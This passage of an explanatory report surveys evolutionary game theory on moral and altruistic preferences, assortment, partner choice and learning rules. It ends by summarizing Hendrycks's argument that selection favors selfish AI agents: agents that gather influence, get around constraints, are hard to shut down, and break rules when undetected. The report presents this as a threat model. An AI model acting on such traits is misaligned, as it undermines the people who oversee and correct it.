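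In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, suppose first movers judge a share a of both honest and dishonest partners correctly, and trust only those they judge honest. Honest second movers then average 3a + (1 − a), and dishonest ones average 5(1 − a) + a. Honest second movers do better only if a is above two-thirds, which is just above the whole range of accuracy from the pooled experiments. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 60 percent, about the accuracy people achieve when they talk face to face and know which game they will play.

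## Matching with one's own kind and choosing partners

If people judge each other's preferences as poorly as those experiments suggest, the visibility of preferences can explain only part of why people care about others. But even a hidden preference can spread if its carriers meet each other unusually often, because some of the good they do then goes to other carriers.

Since William Hamilton's work of 1964, biologists have used matching with one's own kind to explain why relatives help each other. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences such matching favors when agents choose their own behavior and can't see what others want. They concluded that it favors a form of morality in which an agent weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

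### Where assortment comes from

Suppose nearly everyone in a population (the residents) has the same preferences and a few newcomers have different ones. Assortment, σ, is a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a newcomer's chance of meeting a resident, when newcomers are extremely rare. Residents then meet almost only other residents, so σ is a newcomer's chance of meeting another newcomer. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if newcomers meet only each other.

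If each child copies the preferences of one randomly chosen parent, σ is 1/2 between siblings. A child with a rare preference almost certainly has only one parent who holds it, and a sibling has an even chance of copying that same parent. For half-siblings, σ is 1/4. These values are the same whether children inherit the preference or learn it from their parents.

Unrelated people can be assorted too, because new values tend to start in one place and people tend to deal with those nearby. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who form partnerships after they graduate. In one class of 100, a teacher changes the ethics course and 40 students on average adopt the new values. If half of all graduates choose a partner from their own class, a convert's chance of ending up with another convert is

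σ = ½ · 39/99 ≈ 0.20

These students choose classmates as partners for reasons other than shared ethics, and classmates happen to have had the same teacher.

### The theorem

A rare newcomer that plays y among residents who play x meets its own type with probability σ and a resident otherwise. Its average fitness is therefore

(1 − σ)·w(y, x) + σ·w(y, y)

The residents, who meet each other, get w(x, x). They are safe if no y makes the newcomer's fitness higher than that, which means that the best thing a newcomer could do is to play x as well. Residents will choose such an x if they want to maximize

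u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x)

with κ equal to σ. Alger and Weibull call an agent with preferences of this form *Homo moralis*, and κ its degree of morality. The first term is its actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does. With κ at 0 the agent is selfish. With κ at 1 it follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act.

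The theorem has two parts. *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every type that would behave differently as a rare newcomer, provided *Homo moralis* has only one best reply to its own equilibrium behavior. Any other type is unstable if it behaves in only one way among its own kind, and that behavior differs from what *Homo moralis* would do. This second part requires that, for every action, newcomers committed to it can arise.

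Alger and Weibull also assume a very large population whose members meet in pairs. The two roles in a pair are either identical or equally likely to go to each member. Preferences are hidden and continuous, the available actions form a range without gaps, and nobody chooses a partner. When σ is 0, the result reduces to the earlier one for random matching with hidden types, in which selfish behavior is stable.

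The earlier teamwork and fishing games illustrate the effects of assortment. The table gives each agent's effort when everyone has the same degree of morality, with the resulting fitness in brackets.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 1/2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 0.667 (0.444) | 0.8 (0.48) | 1 (0.5) |
| Fishing | 4 (16) | 3.64 (16.53) | 3.33 (16.67) |

If σ is 1/2, as it is for siblings, the teamwork population in the middle column is stable. A rare selfish newcomer would work less and get 0.470, while the residents get 0.48.

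When preferences were visible and pairs formed at random, selection produced altruism in teamwork and spite among fishers. Here selection moves both populations toward their best outcome, because the stable degree of morality depends on σ, not on the payoffs. Alger and Weibull infer that payments and fines can change what moral people do but can't weaken their morality as long as the pattern of matching stays the same.

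Alger and Weibull also expect one person to have several degrees of morality, perhaps a high one in the family and a low one in a large anonymous market. If the business graduates can tell who went to which school, σ is 39/99, or about 0.39, between classmates. It is 0 between graduates of different schools, since only one school taught the new values. We should then expect people to be moral toward their own group and selfish toward others, even if they can't see anyone's values. Alger and Weibull mention language, religion and nationality as possible dividing lines.

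### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the running prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3, because it would get 3 now and also if everyone cooperated. It values defecting at

(1 − κ)·5 + κ·1 = 5 − 4κ

so it is willing to cooperate once κ reaches 1/2. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates if κ is above 1/3.

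The fitness comparison gives the same threshold. If σ is 1/2, a rare defector among cooperators meets another defector half the time and a cooperator half the time, so it averages 0.5·1 + 0.5·5 = 3, no more than the cooperators get. If σ stays at 1/2 as defectors reach a share ε of the population, defectors average 3 − 2ε, which is less than the cooperators' average of 3 − 1.5ε.

When σ is below 1/3, a rare cooperator among defectors gets less than the defectors do. *Homo moralis* then defects, like a selfish agent, and selection favors neither. So a little assortment doesn't always eliminate selfishness.

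The threshold of 1/2 holds only if agents must either cooperate or defect. A newcomer that tosses a coin each time averages 4 against cooperators and 2.25 against its own type, or 3.125 overall when σ is 1/2, so it can invade a population that always cooperates. The theorem covers the version of the game in which agents can choose any probability of cooperating. There, *Homo moralis* cooperates two-thirds of the time at κ = 1/2, and always cooperates only if κ is at least 2/3.

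### Morality and altruism

Unlike an altruist, *Homo moralis* gives no weight to its partner's payoff, but the two often behave the same way. In the teamwork game, for example, altruists of degree 1/2 would also make an effort of 0.8. When both partners make the same effort, a small change in an agent's effort affects its partner's payoff as much as the same change by the partner would affect the agent's own payoff. The two motives therefore lead to the same first-order condition whenever α = κ.

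Altruists and *Homo moralis* behave differently in the earlier coordination game, where partners get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they mismatch. If everyone else chooses b, an altruist does too, because choosing a would leave both it and its partner with nothing. *Homo moralis* values choosing a at 2κ and choosing b at 1, so it switches to a if κ is above 1/2. A partner who chooses b then gets nothing instead of 1. But if σ is also above 1/2, *Homo moralis* spreads, because it averages 2σ while the residents get 1.

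Alger and Weibull describe another case, which Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. It resembles the earlier game with two jobs, except that the better job is worth 2 and the worse one 1, and partners who choose the same job get nothing. In one country, everyone insists on the better job and gets nothing. A selfish or altruistic visitor takes the worse job, so the local partner gets 2. A fully moral visitor asks what rule would be best if everyone followed it, and so chooses at random. The local partner then averages 1 and would have preferred the selfish visitor.

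### A counterexample, and what is left of the contrast

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a game that satisfies the theorem's conditions but contradicts its first part. Fitness in this game is

w(x, y) = 3.36·(x⁴ + y⁴)^¼ − x²

Because of the fourth powers, output depends mostly on whichever partner works harder, so a pair gains if one works a little more and the other a little less. With σ = 1/2, *Homo moralis* residents make an effort of 1.5 and get a fitness of 3.75. A newcomer that is indifferent between efforts of 1.45 and 1.55, and chooses each half the time, gets 3.7512, slightly more than the residents.

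The proof mistakenly relied on a lemma that holds only for agents with concave preferences. Roughly, such agents find a mixture of two efforts at least as good as the efforts themselves. This newcomer's preferences instead have two separate peaks. Akdeniz and colleagues call the failure relatively minor and repair the theorem by restricting it to newcomers whose preferences are concave at the relevant equilibria.

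This repair doesn't address their second objection. The theorem sets aside newcomers that would act exactly like the residents when vanishingly rare, on the assumption that they are harmless. But such newcomers may act differently once a few of them are present. In one example, where output depends on whoever works less, newcomers with any small share ε of the population outearn the residents by ε²/4.

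The objection with the widest consequences concerns coordination. Suppose output depends only on the harder worker's effort, so that fitness is 4 times the larger effort minus the square of one's own. It makes sense for only one partner to work, and the pair can toss a coin to decide who. With σ = 1/2, the results are:

| Population | Effort of the partner chosen to work | Effort of the other | Average fitness |
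|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Altruists, α = 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

The moral agent that loses the toss still makes an effort of 1, which adds nothing to output. It does so because it values what would happen if both partners made that same effort, although they have just agreed not to. Rare altruists among these moral agents average 6.5, more than the residents' 5.5, so they can invade. Rare moral agents among the altruists also average 6.5, but this is less than the residents' 7.5.

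Mixed strategies cause the same problem. In the same game without the coin, moral agents with κ = 1/2 spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average. A newcomer that chooses between efforts of 0.5 and 2.5 with equal probability earns 4.75 on average. *Homo moralis* judges each effort as if its partner would choose the same effort, but two agents who choose at random usually choose different ones.

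One remedy is to let moral agents judge whole plans. The loser of the toss would then ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule "work if chosen, otherwise rest", rather than what would happen if everyone made an effort of 1. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) show in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that no newcomer can do better than residents who reason like this. But they also prove that any equilibrium among such residents is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ.

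The prisoner's dilemma with mixed strategies follows this pattern. Among their own kind, *Homo moralis* and altruists both defect if their weight is at most 1/4 and cooperate if it is at least 2/3. At a weight σ between these values, both cooperate with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ).

So Alger and Weibull's central insight survives: residents are safest if they already do what the most successful newcomer would do. The case for morality over altruism is much weaker. Akdeniz and colleagues find no game in which *Homo moralis* both behaves very differently from altruists and beats them. They also point out that stability requires residents to do better in every equilibrium, so a type automatically counts as stable if there are no equilibria. In some games, *Homo moralis* counts as stable only for this reason.

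Altruists are still at a disadvantage when a population has settled on the worse of two conventions. In the coordination game, they can all keep playing the worse convention, b, when σ is above 1/2, and newcomers that play a can then invade. *Homo moralis* would have switched from b to a without an invasion.

### When agents choose their partners

All of this takes the pattern of matching as given. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents decide whom to deal with, so that assortment becomes a result of their preferences. An outcome in their model specifies who pairs with whom and what each pair has agreed to do. Agreements can include a coin toss to decide who takes which role, or a go-between that privately tells each partner what to do. An outcome is stable if it meets two conditions:

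- **Within pairs:** each partner wants to keep the agreement if the other keeps it.
- **Between pairs:** no two agents would both be better off, by their own preferences, if they left their partners and made an agreement with each other that both would keep.

Wang and Wu call a type dominant if it earns at least as much fitness as any rival in every stable outcome, whether it makes up nearly all of the population or hardly any of it. This is a stricter test than resistance to rare newcomers.

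They first assume that everyone can see everyone's preferences. Selfish agents can fail because they can't keep the best agreements. In one example, partners who take different roles earn 10 between them, 8 for the better role and 2 for the worse. If both insist on the better role, they get 3 each, but a selfish agent always prefers to insist. Changing partners doesn't help, because two selfish agents will always end up with 3 each. Agents that can keep an agreement to toss a coin for the better role average 5.

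Agents that want only the largest total payoff can keep that agreement, but they also fail, because they don't mind who gets the 8 and so will take the worse role every time. Suppose a rival type prefers the better role, each type is half the population, and a fifth of each type is in mixed pairs. The efficiency-seekers then average 0.8·5 + 0.2·2 = 4.4, and their rivals average 0.8·5 + 0.2·8 = 5.6.

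This weakness disappears when the best outcome gives both partners the same payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report. Under random matching, a selfish newcomer can exploit an agent that cares equally about both payoffs. But with partner choice, two such agents paired with defectors would leave them for each other, because they prefer the total payoff of 6 from mutual cooperation to the total of 5 that each produces with a defector. Wang and Wu's results imply that this type is dominant in this game and the selfish type isn't.

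Partial altruism does worse. Two altruists of degree 1/2 can't keep an agreement to always cooperate, since each would rather defect against a sure cooperator. With a go-between, they can at best both cooperate half the time and have one of them defect the other half, for an average payoff of 2.75 instead of 3. Wang and Wu show that for every weight strictly between selfishness and equal concern, the type with that weight loses out in some game.

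Two kinds of preferences are dominant in every game of this kind when types are visible. Both put one goal strictly ahead of the other instead of averaging them:

- A **morally constrained selfish** agent values its own payoff, but only if the pair's total is as large as possible. Otherwise it values the outcome at zero.
- A **parochial efficient** agent values the pair's total, but only if its partner is of its own type. It gets nothing it values from dealing with anyone else.

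In the game with roles worth 8 and 2, a morally constrained selfish agent that keeps ending up with 2 can find another like itself and toss a coin for the roles, which gives both an average of 5. No type can average more than 5 at such an agent's expense. Parochial agents deal only with each other, so when one of them accepts 2, another gets the 8.

### Partner choice when types are hidden

Wang and Wu then assume that agents see only public labels, which may be more or less informative about preferences. Proposing to change partners is risky because an agent of another type may carry the same label, accept the proposal and then not act as proposed. In the model, two agents leave their partners only if the move benefits them however agents of other types with the same labels behave.

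The risk of meeting impostors defeats morally constrained selfish agents. In one example, a pair can earn at most 6, with 4 going to one role and 2 to the other. These agents all start in the worse role. Two of them could leave their partners, pair up and toss a coin for the better role, earning 3 each on average. But an impostor might insist on the better role every time. The agent would then get 2 when it lost the toss, and when it won, both would claim the better role, an outcome it values at zero. If a share q of those with its label are genuine, the agent values the move at 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. This is less than the 2 it already has if fewer than half are genuine, so it stays and its type falls behind.

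Parochial agents in the same position would leave. They place no value on what they get from their current partners, who are of a different type, so even a small chance of finding their own type is an improvement. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents remain dominant in every game when types are hidden. In any stable outcome, partners carry the same label, and if parochial agents might carry that label, the pair earns the largest total it can.

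In the prisoner's dilemma, this means selfish agents can't permanently share a label with parochial ones. Everyone who carries a label must be willing to keep its agreement, but selfish agents will keep only an agreement to defect, which parochial agents would abandon for each other. However, the model describes a population that has already sorted itself. Wang and Wu assume that the labels already contain whatever past behavior has revealed, and they only sketch how repeated changes of partner might produce such labels. It is therefore still unclear how much impostors gain before others find them out, which was the central question in models of deception.

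Cooperation can last without a preference for one's own kind. In one of Wang and Wu's prisoner's dilemmas, two equally common types each care about a partner's payoff only if the partner is of the other type. Agents pair with the other type and cooperate, although two agents of the same type would defect. No small group of newcomers can do better than either type.

Parochial preferences still succeed most widely in this model, but they are a limited improvement on selfishness. Wang and Wu describe them as selfishness at the level of the group. Agents with these preferences, like Alger and Weibull's business graduates, have no reason to be good to outsiders.

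### Measuring moral preferences in people

We can't tell whether someone is moral or altruistic from a prisoner's dilemma alone. A person who cooperates regardless of what they expect their partner to do might be an altruist with a weight above 2/3 or a moral agent with a weight above 1/2. Even the odd pattern of cooperating with expected defectors and defecting against expected cooperators is consistent with either motive at intermediate weights.

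The coordination game better separates altruists from moral agents, because a sufficiently moral agent who expects the other player to choose b would still choose a, and no altruist would. A study therefore needs to record people's choices in several games and their beliefs about what others will do.

Alger and Weibull cite a 1990 analysis by Friedel Bolle and Peter Ockenfels of a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players didn't know each other's motives. Individual moral standards explained the players' behavior better than altruism did. Alger and Weibull also note that people in experiments often say they chose as they did because they wanted to do the right thing, though such explanations fit other motives too. They propose a fuller test in which strangers play a few games, learn how people in general have behaved, and then play again with new partners. Researchers could then estimate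 a fixed degree of morality for each person and compare how well it and other social preferences explain the final behavior.

Akdeniz and colleagues doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain how some people came to have *Homo moralis* preferences, though they don't deny that such people exist, citing a 2020 study by Topi Miettinen and co-authors. If this explanation were right, morality should be strongest in species whose members are closely assorted and bad at reading each other. But genetic differences between human groups are about as large as those between groups of other primates, and people understand what others want far better than other animals do. People also behave morally toward strangers, with whom assortment is close to zero. In the theory's favor, human groups differ more in culture than in genes, which could produce assortment that other species lack.

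For unselfish motives to evolve, assortment also has to be stronger in cooperation than in competition. If people help their neighbors but also compete mainly with them for land or mates, anyone who gains from living among helpful people also faces more successful rivals. When assortment is equally strong in both, the effects cancel and selfishness survives. Kin recognition avoids this problem because it lets people direct help to relatives while competing with everyone.

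The evidence on partner choice is also indirect. Wang and Wu cite several experiments in which people cooperated more when they could choose their partners, because like-minded people found each other. They consider the evidence for an unconditional preference for efficiency inconclusive. They suggest that the usual design, in which the experimenter assigns partners, would miss a parochial preference for efficiency. To test for one, they propose letting people talk and pair up by mutual consent, then checking whether they care more about the total payoff when it involves their partner than when it involves someone else.

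## Competition from fixed rules, and selection across many games

A visible altruist gains in the teamwork game only because its partner responds by working harder. Most of the agents described so far respond this way because the usual model assumes that everyone chooses a best reply to whomever they meet. An agent that always made the same effort would leave the altruist with nothing to gain, and could also take advantage of agents that adjust.

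In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, model competition between fixed agents and reasoning agents. A fixed agent takes the same action whatever its partner is like. A reasoning agent has some degree of altruism, α, and picks the action that best satisfies the resulting preferences, given what it knows about its partner. Before acting, all agents know each fixed agent's action and each reasoning agent's α.

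### How a fixed action exploits a flexible partner

Two selfish fishers on the shared lake each make an effort of 4 and get 16. If one of them instead meets a fixed agent that always makes an effort of 4.29, the selfish fisher's best reply is to cut back to 3.93, which leaves it with 15.43 while the fixed agent gets 16.07. A mildly spiteful fisher gains almost exactly as much, but the fixed agent can do this without spite, as long as others know that it always makes the same effort.

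The partner can also discover the habit by experience. Smead and Zollman (2009), in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, study learners that can't see their partner's type but play against it long enough to find the best reply. In their version of the hawk-dove game, two doves get 2 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 3 while the dove gets 1. A learner that meets a fixed hawk learns to play dove, so the hawk gets 3. When two learners meet, one ends up playing hawk and the other dove, so they average 2. Fixed hawks can therefore invade a population of learners. Smead and Zollman prove that if learning itself lowers fitness even slightly, a population of learners isn't evolutionarily stable in any symmetric game with two players and two actions.

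### Why altruism and spite are no longer the only stable results

The altruists of degree 1/3 in the teamwork game resist this kind of exploitation. When two of them meet, each exerts 0.75 and gets 0.4688. A fixed agent can also get at most 0.4688 from them, by exerting 0.75. But such an agent gets 0.4688 from its own type too, so selection doesn't remove it, and its share can grow by chance.

That growth weakens the altruists' position. A selfish agent earns 0.4649 against an altruist, which recognizes it and works less, but 0.4727 against a partner that always exerts 0.75. Once about half the population follows the fixed rule, selfish newcomers earn more than the residents. Newcomers that work only slightly less than the residents can enter when even fewer agents follow the rule.

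Altruists would also struggle to enter a population that started with fixed agents. Suppose everyone always exerts 0.667, the effort that two selfish agents would choose. An altruist of degree 1/3 would work harder, but the residents wouldn't change their effort in response, so it would earn less than they do, just as it did when its preferences were hidden. A selfish reasoning agent would exert 0.667 and earn the same as everyone else, so it could enter by drift.

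DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric two-player games in which best replies and equilibria are unique. The fixed action played in the base game's Nash equilibrium is stable, and so is any degree of altruism or spite that was already stable among reasoning agents. Both are only neutrally stable, meaning that no newcomer earns more than the residents but some earn just as much. Altruism in the teamwork game and spite on the lake therefore remain possible outcomes of selection, but they are no longer the only ones.

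### A small cost of reasoning

Working out a best reply to each partner is presumably harder than repeating one action. Suppose it reduces fitness by 0.001 in the teamwork game. The altruists now get 0.4678, and fixed agents that exert 0.75 replace them because they still get 0.4688. But once nobody adjusts to their partner, agents can increase their fitness by exerting less. Agents with lower fixed efforts spread until everyone exerts 0.667, the only effort that is a best reply to itself. A selfish agent that works out best replies would also exert 0.667 there, but its fitness would be 0.001 lower.

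This happens however small the cost is. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the fixed Nash action is then the only stable strategy, and that it is evolutionarily stable in the full sense. The effect on payoffs depends on the game. The teamwork population's payoff falls from 0.4688 to 0.4444, while the spiteful fishers' payoff rises from 15.63 to 16.

The proof requires a single equilibrium, and flexible agents can survive in games with several. In Smead and Zollman's hawk-dove game, neither action is a best reply to itself. If learning lowers a flexible agent's payoff by 0.1, these learners coexist with fixed hawks when hawks make up 55 percent of the population, and both types average a payoff of 1.35. In a prisoner's dilemma, learners die out because they learn to defect, and fixed defectors do the same without the loss from learning.

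### The cost of a separate rule for every game

So far, a fixed agent has needed only one rule because it has played only one game. With many games, it must either learn a separate action for each or make do with the same action in several. A reasoning agent can use the same α in every game and work out what to do in each.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize a fixed agent by ε_P for each different action it uses. They penalize a reasoning agent by ε_P only once, for its α, plus a small fixed amount, ε_R, for reasoning.

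An example with two equally common games, both with m = 1, shows the trade-off. Efforts are complements in the first game (k = 0.5) and substitutes in the second (k = −0.5). Alone, the first game would favor a degree of altruism α of 1/3, and the second would favor −0.2. An agent that must use one α for both games does best at about 0.15 when everyone else also uses that value. This is closer to 1/3 than to −0.2 because people work harder when their efforts are complements, so more fitness is at stake in that game.

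Suppose all residents reason with an α of 0.15, ε_P is 0.002 and ε_R is 0.00001. The table compares these residents with the best possible newcomers that follow a fixed rule.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, one α for both games | 0.3090 | 0.00201 | 0.3070 |
| Fixed, a separate effort for each game | 0.3104 | 0.004 | 0.3064 |
| Fixed, the same effort in both games | 0.2921 | 0.002 | 0.2901 |

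A fixed agent that tailors its effort to each game gains 0.0014 in payoff, which is less than the deduction for the second rule it needs. If ε_P were 0.001, the gain would exceed the deduction, and fixed agents could invade. Mild altruism can therefore be stable again, but only if the deduction for each rule is large enough.

### The simulations

DiGiovanni and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with pairs of such games. Ten agents began with random strategies and updated them over 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population. It switched to a random strategy instead with a probability that started at 1 percent and fell to zero after round 20. In every simulation, m was 1 and ε_R was 0.00001.

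First, they paired a game in which partners' efforts barely affected each other (k = 0.001) with one whose k ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. Agents played both equally often, and ε_P was 0.001. The surviving agents were altruistic when the second game's k was clearly positive and spiteful when it was clearly negative, and more strongly so the further k was from zero. When this k was between −0.1 and 0.1, α stayed close to zero. When it was −0.01, the two games were so alike that fixed agents with a single action won.

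Next, they set ε_P at 0.002 and varied how often agents played each game:

- With k at 0.5 and −0.5, an even mix produced altruism, as in the example above.
- With k at −0.75 and 0.05, spite evolved even when the first game was uncommon. Once it made up about a tenth of encounters, making it more common hardly changed α.
- With k at 0.75 and −0.05, the same thing happened in the other direction, and a small share of strongly complementary games was enough for altruism.
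- When one of the two games made up only one encounter in 20,000, fixed agents with one action won, because reasoning about so rare a game didn't cover even its tiny cost.

The last set of simulations varied ε_P for the games with k at 0.5 and −0.5. When rules cost nothing, most populations settled on the base games' Nash actions. A cost of 0.0015 was enough for reasoning agents to win in every mix. At costs between these, populations often swung between selfish reasoning agents and fixed agents that exploited them.

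The population wasn't always better off when reasoning agents won. When up to 70 percent of the games had the negative k, total payoff with reasoning agents was the highest that mix of games produced at any cost level. At 90 percent, reasoning agents were spiteful, and the total was close to the lowest.

These simulations show which α survives once reasoning wins, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning would win. DiGiovanni and colleagues chose values of ε_P just high enough for reasoning to win, and these were 100 to 200 times ε_R. They admit that the ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to reason once, whereas it must learn each new rule and recognize when to use it. However, their cost function includes no cost for reasoning agents to learn each game's payoffs. If learning a game's payoffs costs about as much as learning what to do in it, reasoning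 loses much of its cost advantage.

### The secret handshake at a price

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that newcomers with a secret handshake can fail to invade, even though all the stable outcomes in these simulations are inefficient and so should be open to such an invasion. The handshake is complex, they say, because it requires treating residents and fellow newcomers differently. They therefore give it a payoff penalty, ε_H, larger than the penalty for ordinary reasoning. Against fixed agents that play the Nash action, a very rare newcomer can at best match their payoff before losing ε_H, so it dies out.

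The reply works only while newcomers are rare enough. As with the handshake in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, the newcomers' gains outweigh their losses once they meet each other often enough, which a little assortment could bring about.

It is also less secure when the residents reason, as they do in the simulations with many games. Then only the difference between the two costs protects them. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that a large enough ε_H would prevent the handshake from invading.

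### Selection among ways of learning

The standard model also assumes that agents reach equilibrium before selection changes the mix of types. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and compares two ways of learning. Pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and from time to time each considers a small change to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it raises its own payoff. A team learner mostly tries to raise the pair's total payoff when their payoffs are about equal, and to narrow the gap when they aren't.

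In the main example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 percent of runs, and usually both defected. When just one of the two was a team learner, most pairs cooperated.

If both start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate some of the time. It learns to cooperate in response to its partner's cooperation, until the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. The team learner needs both of its aims. Learners that aimed only to raise the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while their partners defected, and learners that aimed only for equality got equal but low payoffs.

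Which type spreads depends on how long learning lasts before selection acts. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learners always do better. With more than about 60, team learners take over even from a small initial share. In between, whichever type is already common can keep the other out.

Given enough time, team learners also win in the other prisoner's dilemmas and the stag hunts that McAvoy and colleagues simulated. They can fail to take over in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff, even if the selfish learners divide it unequally. The simulations pit only two learning rules against each other, so they don't test whether team learners would survive a rival designed to exploit them.

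McAvoy and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. One program was generous, and the other was extortionate, meaning it was built to earn more than its opponent. Against either program, a person would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. People started by cooperating 31 percent of the time with both. By the end, they cooperated 85 percent of the time with the generous program but only 33 percent with the extortionate one. A dislike of unequal payoffs can explain this difference, but selfish learning can't. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer.

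A self-interested learner can gain by attending less closely to payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) models selection on how closely agents attend to payoffs when they revise their choices. In one game, a lone defector gets 1.5 and its cooperating partner 0.1, while two defectors get nothing. A careless learner getting 0.1 often switches to defection because it gives up so little. Its attentive partner then gets nothing and usually switches to cooperation. The careless learner is therefore the lone defector more often, much as a fixed hawk is. Selection in this game stops short of perfect attention, although attention carries no fitness penalty. In most prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, selection keeps making learners more attentive, and they defect more and earn less.

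Selfish learners can also come to cooperate without a team learner. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each adjusting to the whole population at once. The learners ended up defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but cooperating and forgiving some defections when their speeds varied widely. When everyone had stopped forgiving defection, the slow learners were still rewarding cooperation, so the rest gained by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin keep each agent's speed fixed, so they don't show whether selection would preserve the variation in speed that cooperation needs.

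### One motive for many games

A motive that does well in one game may do badly in most others. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) generated thousands of random two-player, two-action games and calculated how well several motives did on average. Some agents valued their own payoff, some the sum of both payoffs, and some the amount by which they beat their partner. A fourth type wanted to minimize regret, the difference between what it got and the most it could have got given its partner's choice.

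Galeazzi and Franke first assumed that agents have no idea what their partner will do and guard against the worst case. Suppose action A yields 10 if the partner also chooses A and 0 otherwise, while action B always yields 1. A cautious selfish agent chooses B, because its worst case is 1 instead of 0. A cautious regret-minimizer chooses A, because it could miss out on at most 1 by choosing A but on 9 by choosing B. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 each, while two regret-minimizers get 10 each.

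Against a cautious regret-minimizer, another agent of the same type averaged 6.63 across all the games, a selfish agent 6.46, an altruist 6.28 and a competitive agent 5.94. Galeazzi and Franke prove that regret minimization is the only evolutionarily stable motive of the four under these conditions.

Self-interest loses to regret minimization only under deep uncertainty, when an agent has no definite estimate of what its partner will do. An agent with such an estimate makes the same choice whether it minimizes expected regret or maximizes its own expected payoff. Altruists and competitive agents did worse partly because other agents could not see their preferences and so did not respond to them.

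When preferences are visible, the mix of games can determine whether an agent is kind to those who can't reward it. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, study the same mixture of ultimatum and dictator games as Berninghaus and colleagues, but their agents dislike unequal payoffs instead of reciprocating. If an agent's dislike of inequality can differ between the two kinds of game, selection favors agents that insist on nearly equal splits in ultimatum games and give nothing in dictator games.

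If agents must have the same dislike of inequality in ultimatum and dictator games, the outcome depends on how often they play each. When up to about 80 percent of the games are ultimatum games, proposers offer 41 percent of the sum in those games and nothing in dictator games. Above that share, they start to give in dictator games too, and both kinds of offer approach an even split as dictator games become rarer. However, if each additional unit of inequality bothers agents less than the last, they never give anything in dictator games, whatever the mix.

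When agents play several games, we can't always predict what will evolve by averaging what would evolve in each game alone. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, found that fair behavior is more likely to evolve when agents play both the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game than when they play either one by itself.

When an agent carries one motive into everything it does, whether that motive spreads depends on how often the agent meets each kind of game and how much is at stake there. Success in any single game is therefore weak evidence of whether the motive will spread. A few strongly cooperative or competitive encounters can outweigh many in which the motive makes little difference. The more easily the agent can adopt a different motive for each setting, the less its kindness in one setting will carry over to another.

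## The argument that selection favors selfish AI agents

In the models so far, types spread according to a payoff that the modeler chooses. AI systems spread when people buy them, build on them or imitate them, and some may come to spread by copying themselves. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will probably favor systems that spread at people's expense. His argument does not require malicious machines or a sudden leap by one superintelligent system.

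### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. AI agents differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries has more influence over which kinds spread than the wishes of careful designers.
3. Agents that gain resources and influence, get around constraints and are hard to shut down spread more than agents that don't.
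4. These traits amount to selfishness, because they help an agent spread at people's expense.
5. The mechanisms that lead evolved creatures to cooperate won't make AI agents cooperate with people once the agents are far more capable.

It follows that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Premise 1 restates three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, retention and differences in fitness. None of them requires genes, or even reproduction. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. In Hendrycks's example, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome, so the design spread even through a rival.

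Hendrycks supports premise 2 with the history of AI. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were harder to understand, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. Hendrycks thinks competition could push people much further. If a country at war believes that giving its weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back means certain defeat, its leaders may well take the risk.

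Premise 3 rests partly on a comparison between a system that is easy to deactivate and one so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be running next year. Hendrycks also compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second may rarely break the law, but it does better whenever it can do so undetected, because it has more options.

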